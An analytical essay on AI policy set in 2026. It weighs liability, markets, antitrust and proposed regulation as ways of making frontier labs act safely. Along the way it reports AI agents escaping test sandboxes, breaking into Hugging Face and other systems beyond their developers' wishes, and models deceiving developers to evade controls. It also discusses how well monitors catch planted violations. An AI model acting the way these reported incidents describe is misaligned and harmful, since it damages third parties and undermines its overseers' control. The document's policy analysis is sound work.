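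Two of the factors Shavell considered favour regulation: a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may escape a lawsuit. In both cases it expects to pay less than the harm it risks, so it takes too little care. Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

Frontier labs know far more about their models than any government does, which supports Huang's argument. But their knowledge has gaps. AISI's simulated supply-chain test revealed a weakness in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own hacking exercise had missed. The auditors Huang supports would also reduce the difference in knowledge between labs and governments, which would weaken one of the main reasons for preferring courts to regulators.

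Inability to pay is the larger problem. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion is about to release an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion.

The company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most

0.01 × $1.3 trillion = $13 billion.

The public bears the other $37 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 billion would be worth the price to society, but a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it. Even the $13 billion figure is probably too high, because much of a lab's market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future. After a disaster, customers would leave and that value would fall before any court could distribute it.

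In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that defendants who are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay what a court orders, take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since part of each premium would cover losses that they would otherwise leave to their victims.

The problem is smaller under some legal rules than under others. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would halve the risk from 1% to 0.5%, saving the public $25 billion in expected harm. If the company is liable for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the precaution lowers its expected liability by only $6.5 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. But if the company is liable only when it was negligent, and a court would regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the company's entire $13 billion expected liability,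 so the company has a reason to spend the $10 billion.

A negligence rule can make even a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe behave carefully. But the rule works only if the company knows roughly what a court will require, and nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a frontier agent. An official safety standard could help courts decide, and regulation would then make liability work better instead of replacing it.

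Huang's argument is much stronger for smaller accidents, because a large lab can pay for the damage. If an agent deletes a company's customer records and causes $20 million of damage, the lab can compensate the company in full. The company knows about the loss, knows whose agent caused it and can base a claim on its contract with the lab.

The threat of prison could in principle deter executives even when their company has run out of money. But crimes such as breaking into a computer usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to show if an agent chose the target against its developers' wishes.

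### Lawsuits that come late or never come

Victims cannot sue until they know they have been harmed. Services Australia did not notice the break-in at its Medicare portal, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before it knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. Both learned from OpenAI who was responsible. Suing would be much harder if an agent concealed its actions or a lab did not disclose them.

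A victim who knows who did it usually still has to prove that the lab was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the damage. The best evidence is in the lab's records of what the agent did, how the lab tested it and what the staff knew. Courts can order a lab to hand over such records, but only after someone has a good enough reason to sue.

Suppose victims of the $5 trillion accident would have a one in four chance of winning. The company's expected liability falls from $13 billion to $3.25 billion. If it would pay only after five years and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the figure falls to about $2 billion. Courts sometimes add interest for the delay, and sometimes award punitive damages to make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability, but they can't collect more than the company has.

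To apply these figures to the two-lab table, suppose each point is worth $10 billion. A lab that ships gains one point over a lab that waits, so it would wait only if its expected liability exceeded $10 billion. It would wait if that liability were $13 billion but ship if it were $2 billion, even though the expected harm to everyone is $50 billion. The odds of winning and the length of the wait are invented, but they do not have to be extreme to reverse the decision.

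Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. If agents filled public software projects with malicious code, millions of people might each lose a little time and trust, but not enough to hire a lawyer. If a stolen model helped criminals for years, no one could tell which of their victims had been harmed because of it. In the most extreme case, which worries Hinton and some of the labs' employees, there might be no survivors to bring a lawsuit.

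Liability also does little to address near misses. AISI judged that its July test runs had narrowly avoided harm in several cases, and the nine incidents of 2026 caused little damage in total. A court would award little for them, even though they revealed serious faults. A regulator could require a lab to fix such a fault before it hurts anyone.

Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so Huang may be able to test his own argument. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face would probably have sought damages from OpenAI if Nvidia had owned it at the time. Even a complete victory might not have changed OpenAI's behaviour much. Unless the stolen data proved very valuable, the damages would mostly cover the cost of investigating and repairing the systems, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford.

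According to Dina, Huang also complained to Klein about chief executives who want exemptions from antitrust or product liability law so they can slow down, a request he found unprecedented. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei's later proposals for legislation would keep companies liable for damage even if they comply with the new rules.

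### What investors and customers have shown so far

Investors have not clearly rewarded a cautious lab or punished a careless one, which makes Huang's claim about markets harder to judge. The closest thing to a reward is the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares that WPXI reported on 30 November, the day the company announced its training delay.

The rise on 30 November is poor evidence that caution pays, though someone who agrees with Huang could read it that way. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and index funds had to buy the shares that day. Amodei's essay also covered much besides the delay, including a call for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals. The prospectus had already mentioned the delay in October, and if investors had taken it into account by then, something else caused the rise.

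The rise also does not show that investors would accept delaying the launch of a profitable product, because the model in question did not yet exist.

There is also little sign that investors have punished labs for incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four by mid-September, and in November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. It might have raised more without the incidents, but they evidently did not put investors off. OpenAI has no listed shares, so investors' reaction cannot be judged from its share price. According to Ingham, Altman has postponed the company's stock market debut until 2027.

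Investors may have been right not to react, since the incidents cost Anthropic little. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it falls when harm to other people is likely to cost the company money. If lawsuits are unlikely to succeed, a company could endanger many people without much effect on its share price.

Customers are better placed to punish some faults than others. A business will soon abandon an agent that deletes its files, which gives labs a good commercial reason to make agents obedient. Zuckerberg was probably thinking of such customers when he predicted that labs that neglect alignment will fall behind. But a business may never find out that its agent broke into somebody else's website to get a better price, and if it does find out, it may care less than the website's owner does.

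For the market to discipline labs, customers also need to know about the labs' failures. Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google did not announce this until a newspaper reported it in September, so no customer could have taken the breaches into account before then. Even people who share Huang's faith in markets therefore have a reason to want labs to report their incidents promptly.

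### The lead over China

Opponents also argue that new rules would slow the United States down. Ingham reports that Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development because he wants the country to keep its lead over China. Huang has warned against "premature regulation". According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he told Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that it would be "really quite unfortunate" if Americans feared AI so much that they regulated it out of industry. Khanna replied that other industries succeed under regulation and that well-made rules could help make American AI the best.

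A law that delayed every American lab by six months could use up most or all of their lead over Chinese labs, which is a serious concern. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

How much a law would slow a lab depends on what it forbids, though. A rule against selling an agent that fails a safety test would still let the lab keep training and improving its models. A limit on training would slow the lab much more. The argument about China is therefore stronger against slowing research than against blocking the release of a particular agent.

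The argument about lost time also counts against Huang's own advice. If a lab voluntarily holds back a model for three months because it doubts the model's safety, the country loses the same three months as it would if a regulator had ordered the delay. A clumsy rule may also delay safe models, whereas a chief executive stops only when she sees a problem. This is a reason to write the rule carefully, but the comparison assumes that she will stop when she should.

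The liability argument is also limited when it comes to China, because the two players in the table could be countries, each afraid of falling behind the other. No court can make a government pay for racing ahead, so *L* is close to zero and both keep going. A law that applied only to American labs would not solve this either. That is why the letter's signers ask for an international effort. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Trump's administration has argued that international rules would hobble America.

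Huang's position on China has drawn scrutiny. On 1 December, the leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours about national security and Nvidia's compliance with export rules, which he says the company follows. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) adds that he had resigned as chief executive on 12 November over his personal conduct, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for him. None of this makes Huang wrong that existing laws are enough, but he is now answering questions about whether Nvidia obeyed one of them.

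### Rules that could protect the largest labs

In July, Huang told policymakers in Washington to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He suggested that some companies hoped the government would help by "creating regulations to their advantage", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

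Rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for audits that cost $50 million a year. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of that on audits. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half, and might close or sell itself to the larger lab. The public would get safer models from fewer companies, which could then charge more.

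In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, giving the company's critics something new to cite. UA.News, citing the news site Semafor, reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then publicly promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The leak shows that Anthropic was privately trying to influence the details of legislation, as companies in every industry do. It doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted to keep competitors out.

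The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. UA.News reports that he thinks real capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. An industry that wanted to write its own rules quietly would be unlikely to start by telling everyone that its products might be catastrophic.

Tabarrok's point is persuasive about the present debate but less so about what comes after it. Once Congress passes a law, officials will spend years writing standards, licensing auditors and deciding which models count as dangerous. The labs will stay interested in this work after the public has lost interest in most of it, so the slow, private process he describes could begin then.

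A rule can be good even if its supporters are proven to have selfish motives. Fire door makers profit when the law requires fire doors, but the doors still save lives. Those who worry about regulatory capture can ask for a law that exempts small developers, lets independent bodies set the standards and makes lobbying public. They could also reasonably prefer no law to a badly captured one, but they would need to show that the loss of competition would do more harm than the dangerous agents the law would stop.

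Nvidia has a stake in this argument too. It benefits when many companies compete to buy chips, so rules that drove smaller developers out of business could leave it with fewer customers. Origo observes that Nvidia's interest does not refute what Huang says. Likewise, Anthropic's interest does not refute what Anthropic says.

### Why rival labs cannot simply agree to slow down

If both labs in the table agreed to hold back, they would get 3 each instead of 2, without needing a regulator or a lawsuit. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or wait longer for better products. Each lab may decide on its own to slow down, but it risks breaking the law if it promises a rival that it will.

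A good motive may not protect an agreement among labs to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped members of a society of professional engineers from competing on price. The engineers had argued that cheap bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would have to explain why their case is different.

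On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

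The plaintiffs also cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination had begun earlier. The signers admit in the letter that no company can easily slow down alone, to explain why they need the government's help. The plaintiffs use the same admission to explain why the companies would want a deal.

The plaintiffs argue that the law does not permit competitors "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted by CBS News. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own. They also do not oppose labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between the companies control its safety.

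To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Publicly praising a rival's essay may not amount to promising to follow its recommendations. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay appeared, which counts against a pact to slow down. OpenAI had an independent reason for its September pause, since one of its agents had reached the internet. However, Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Amodei made it, and a court might ask whether the companies had discussed anything else.

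Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would allow labs to hold certain conversations about safety. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and governments, called the plan for labs to set standards together "a cartel by any other name". Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, also expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues.

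Some kinds of cooperation between labs are riskier than others. If labs warn one another about a flaw that lets agents escape a sandbox, their customers lose nothing and everyone is somewhat safer. Origo, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed an industry standards body and independent checks on the most advanced models. A shared test for dangerous behaviour would probably be easier to defend than a shared release date, though smaller rivals such as Cohere could object if the largest labs designed the test to suit themselves.

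A law that slowed every lab would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with one another. Huang doesn't want such a law, and his complaint to Klein suggests that he has little sympathy for an antitrust waiver either. Without a law or a waiver, each lab has to decide alone whether to ship an agent. It will hold back if it expects to lose more than it gains by shipping, but otherwise the public has to rely on the lab's conscience.

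Labs could still hold back without an agreement or a law. The labs in the table choose only once, but real labs release models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each lab holds back until the other ships, and then ships in every later round. A lab that ships first gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If it cares about more than the next round or two, it does better by holding back.

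Antitrust law generally does not forbid a company from holding back in the hope that others will follow, as long as they have not agreed to do so. But this works only if each lab can see whether its rivals are holding back, and delays inside a lab are hard for outsiders to check. The labs must also expect the race to continue, because a company that believes the first to automate AI research will win for good sees no later rounds in which it could lose by going ahead now.

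## Which laws can stop a release and what the proposals would add

A law that bound every lab could stop a careless company from taking customers from a careful one. The frontier AI laws in Europe, California and New York require labs to assess risks, publish plans and report incidents, but they don't require a lab to get permission before releasing a model. In 2026, when the US government wanted to hold back models, it reportedly had to use an export law.

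### The rules in December 2026

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers use inside the lab? | Who judges the risk? | Can it stop a release beforehand? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Partly | The lab, then the European Commission | No prior approval, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
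| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, through risk reports | The lab | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, much as in California | The lab | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| White House accord of 29 September | No | Only as far as each company chooses | The lab, its auditors and a board committee | No | None |
| US export law | Yes | Hardly | The Commerce Department | Yes, if the release needs a licence | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches |

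The EU AI Act is the strongest law written for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

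The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue refused, it could face a fine of $1.5 billion. But the Commission would normally act only after a release, and only for the European market.

The Act is weaker on what happens inside a lab, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that sells a model with systemic risk must still consider dangers that arise while it develops the model. But the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for sale, so it probably fell outside the Act.

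California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of this. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state can also fine them for breaking their own framework, so their commitments have some legal force. But a commitment must be clear enough to show that a company broke it, and OpenAI's standard for Critical models may not be, because it is undefined.

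SB 53 imposes only a narrow duty to report incidents. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lab could argue that it had nothing to report. The $1 million fine is also small for a large company, equal to about ten and a half minutes of revenue for one that takes in $50 billion a year.

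The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and governor then agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's, although New York gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

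In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither version included a power to stop a release. Illinois, where the relevant bill is SB 315, has enacted safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

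The White House accord applies nationwide, but only to the six companies that signed it, and they can leave without penalty. Amodei welcomed it but argues that the public is put at risk if even one company retreats from its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Export law has more force. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian report on the AI Kill Switch Act, Representative Lieu said the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a while, which he found awkward. Anthropic says it was its own decision not to release Mythos publicly for months. Both accounts may be true, since a lab can choose to delay a release and later learn that the law requires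 the delay.

An export law can stop a general release because a product sold online reaches foreigners on the first day. But the law is meant to keep technology away from certain countries and people, and it sets no standard for whether an agent stays within its authorised scope. A lab could also keep using the model domestically. Lieu's bill would instead make companies report incidents to the government and prepare a formal response, which could range from slowing a model down to shutting it off.

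### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Lawyers in California are trying to use a much older statute against the labs. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a judge can order a company to stop such a practice even if it takes place before a product is on sale.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of knowingly testing its technology without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a count that probably includes many minor incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. That reply doesn't show that OpenAI tested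 its models safely, though it may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue.

Bonta is seeking money and a court order against the practices, according to the Russian trade site Sostav. If he wins, a judge could set conditions for OpenAI's tests, which SB 53 gives no official the power to do. But the case could take years, and it concerns only one company.

Four nonprofits had asked for much more on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) also confirms the case.

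The complaint quotes the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). It lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from researching such systems on its own (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

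By mid-November no court had ruled on these claims. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they have lost money or property, because this law requires it of private plaintiffs. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means and supervise five very complicated companies, which judges are usually reluctant to do without guidance from a legislature. The labs are also defending the antitrust suit by subscribers who accuse them of agreeing to slow down.

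Government inquiries have so far produced information but no limits on releases. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the labs. It enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could compare a lab's public statements about safety with its conduct, but it does not license models. The European Commission has asked labs for information. If it did so under its formal powers, an incomplete or misleading answer could lead to a fine. An Australian parliamentary hearing on the Medicare breach revealed the messages about OpenAI's slow warning.

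None of the main bills in the US Congress had become law by early December. Republicans keep control until January, and in October the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz feared they would use their last weeks in control to replace state laws with weak federal ones. The Democrats who take over then are divided about how strictly to regulate AI. Representative Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and promoted the ban on superintelligence that he and Senator Sanders have proposed, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

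### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei had already called for a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, with the Federal Aviation Administration as his example, as Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports. His essay of 30 November extends that power to what labs do before a release. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarises its five principles in some detail:

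1. A lab would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before a release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators alone.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
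3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as large banks admit supervisors.
4. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait considerably, and safety work would probably be exempt.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. It could block the training or use of a model that passed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

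For the fifth principle, Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. He considered capping the computing power labs use to make models more capable, but prefers blocking individual models, according to UA.News.

These principles would cover the stages at which all nine of the year's incidents happened, which no American AI statute clearly does now. They would not automatically make those stages safe, because most of the incidents happened during hacking tests, and a law that required more of these tests would give agents more chances to escape. Such a law would also need standards for the sandboxes in which labs and evaluators run the tests.

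### What a waiting period would do

Amodei wants the fourth principle to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's models can't do this but that models may soon be able to. He compares the wait to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which slow a chain reaction without stopping it.

A simple calculation supports the comparison. Suppose each new model does the research for the next one. If that work takes *b* days and the law adds a wait of *w* days, the lab produces 365/(*b* + *w*) generations a year.

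| Time a model needs to build its successor | Generations a year with no wait | With Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

If labs had to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build another, a slow lab would lose less than one generation a year, and even an extremely fast lab would be limited to about four. The wait would give people time to study each model. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on itself gives much less protection, because it would allow up to 26 generations a year.

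The effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because a lab could keep working with its previous model during the wait, and that model might be nearly as good. The exemption for safety work would also be hard to police. Better monitoring software is safety work, but the same improvement to a coding agent can speed up every other project at the lab. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work under its voluntary rule. A law could give that decision to the embedded evaluators, who would at least see what the staff were doing.

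### The draft bill and its billion-dollar threshold

Six weeks before the essay appeared, the news site Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft was considerably weaker than what Amodei later asked for.

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | It poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | It poses an unacceptable risk, or passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards |
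| Who would decide | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency, under a defined procedure |
| What would happen to state laws | Federal rules would replace those on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States could go further in most areas |

Under the draft, the danger also had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the labs periodically and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. No other federal agency could halt a model by itself.

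Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not have stopped a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also could not have stopped one almost certain to do $900 million of damage. A thousand break-ins that cost $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. Business Today reports that the draft mirrored SB 53's language.

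In California, a threshold of this size mainly determines which risks a lab has to plan for. Anthropic's draft gave it a more serious role, using it to decide when the government could act at all. None of the year's nine incidents came close to the threshold. Even if a lab had repeated all of them every month, the Commerce Department would have had no grounds to go to court unless an evaluator was convinced that something far worse was imminent.

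The case for a high threshold is stronger for a model already on sale than for one that nobody depends on yet. Shutting down a product that thousands of businesses use is drastic, and courts can compensate the victims of smaller accidents afterwards. A law could set a high threshold for shutting down a model and a lower one for delaying its release.

Safety advocates reacted fiercely. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. That could well be true, because a ban on action by other agencies might have prevented improvised measures such as using export law.

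Charlie Bullock viewed the bill more favorably, in comments included in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he thought political support for safety had grown since the summer, and that a new bill should go further than the old one.

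Anthropic's June framework also went further on state law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that it wanted Congress to override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict. The framework also called for evaluators with no financial ties to the labs, and for a system of assigning them so that companies could not pick the most lenient. The draft, by contrast, let a lab pay its auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

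Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he defended common federal standards for disclosure and incident reports. He promised to make clearer that states would keep an important role in other areas, such as standards for evaluators and a lab's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz found this an improvement but still unacceptable, because states would give up powers in return for a federal standard that was not very strong.

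Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz quotes him. This answers much of the criticism, but he stated it as a principle rather than as legislative text. The revised bill will show more about what Anthropic is prepared to accept.

### OpenAI's rising limits

Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were "vastly beyond our understanding", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

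The limit would rise in steps, and to pass each one, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards for the next. The requirements for the first step would focus on whether people can monitor the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is a sensible place to start because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

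For example, such a rule might forbid a lab from training a model below a perplexity of 5 until its monitors caught 99 of every 100 planted violations. Both numbers are invented, and OpenAI has proposed no thresholds. A fixed measure would let a regulator predict when a lab would reach a threshold, because perplexity falls fairly steadily as labs use more computing power for training.

Perplexity is an odd measure of how far a model exceeds people, because language models have predicted the next word better than people for years, including models nobody would have called intelligent. A lower score does not show whether a model has learned to break into computers or hide its reasoning. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to be the main basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

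The larger gap is enforcement. OpenAI's leaders write that the labs alone should not decide how far superintelligence may surpass people, as Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports, but they do not propose who should. Amodei names an agency and would give it the power to block a model. Until OpenAI does something similar, its rivals remain free to reject the limits it proposes.

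### Whether regulators know enough

Officials who block a model need to understand it well enough to see when the lab's own safety team is wrong. Few people outside the frontier labs can do this, and the labs pay far more than a government does. Hot Air adds that many of the outside experts belong to the same movement and social circles as Anthropic's founders. It supports this mostly with insinuation, but a regulator would have good reason to worry about auditors who hope for a job at the company they audit.

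The shortage also affects the order in which a government can act. OpenAI's June proposals rely on a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the proposals read as a list of duties but are a sequence of steps, and that OpenAI left out the prerequisites. For instance, Congress can order comparable tests next year, but someone first has to develop them and hire people who can run them.

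However, regulators do not need to know everything a lab knows. AISI, a government body, caught a weakness in Astra that OpenAI had missed. The law can also put the burden of proof on the lab, so that the agency has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which is easier than producing it. Amodei would license private organisations to do much of the testing. The main danger is that Congress imposes the duties without funding the agency to enforce them. An agency with 20 overworked examiners would either delay every model or approve them all.

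### Officials who could abuse the power

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but ignores how to align the officials who could switch it off. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A serious worry is that a government that can block any frontier model can punish a company whose chief executive has criticised the president, or demand favours before it allows a release. Bullock thinks even people who take safety seriously might want to limit emergency shutdown powers, because a hostile president could easily abuse them.

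Anthropic's draft addressed the problem by requiring the Commerce Department to go to a judge. This makes abuse harder, because the government has to produce evidence and the company can answer it, but it also takes time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported by Sostav. The draft gave evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, so an evaluator who used all of that time could have reported after such an attack was over, and the department would have begun to prepare its case only then.

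A law could avoid this by letting the agency stop a model at once for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The delay matters less before a release, because a week in court costs the company some revenue but exposes no customers to the model. The case for requiring a judge's approval in advance is therefore much stronger for withdrawing a product than for postponing one.

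### Rivals outside American law

An American law would bind American labs, while Chinese developers have released new flagship models almost every month this year. Hot Air reports that one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra in November on an index from the company Respan. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions published a plan for AI that improves its own successors. If such work succeeds while American labs wait, the most capable agents could come from companies that American evaluators cannot enter.

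Amodei replies that the United States can be careful if it keeps its lead, and that export controls can help it keep that lead. According to InfoCom, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end remote access from China to data centres. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Mowshowitz names three bills Amodei supports for this purpose, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

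A single index can make two models look closer than they are. On other measures, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so one wait of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than the gap. But a lab would have to wait again with every significantly better model, and repeated waits could use up its lead unless export controls also slowed Chinese developers. Nobody can be sure how much they would. The objection is much weaker against a power to block a release, because the lab could continue its research.

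There is also some common ground with China, whose AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement in AI. An agreement still looks distant. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", and the criticism has some merit, because he asks China to cooperate on safety while proposing to cut off its supply of chips.

### Thresholds that nobody has defined

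Both sets of proposals depend on terms that are not yet defined. Amodei's waiting period applies to a "significantly more capable" model, and his agency could block an "unacceptable" risk. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, calls OpenAI's evolving limits "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

He is right that a limit which can always be raised may never stop anyone. Whether it does depends on who decides when to raise it. If a lab can raise it whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards, the limit adds little to the frameworks labs already have. If an agency has to agree, the lab may have to wait even when it is certain it is ready.

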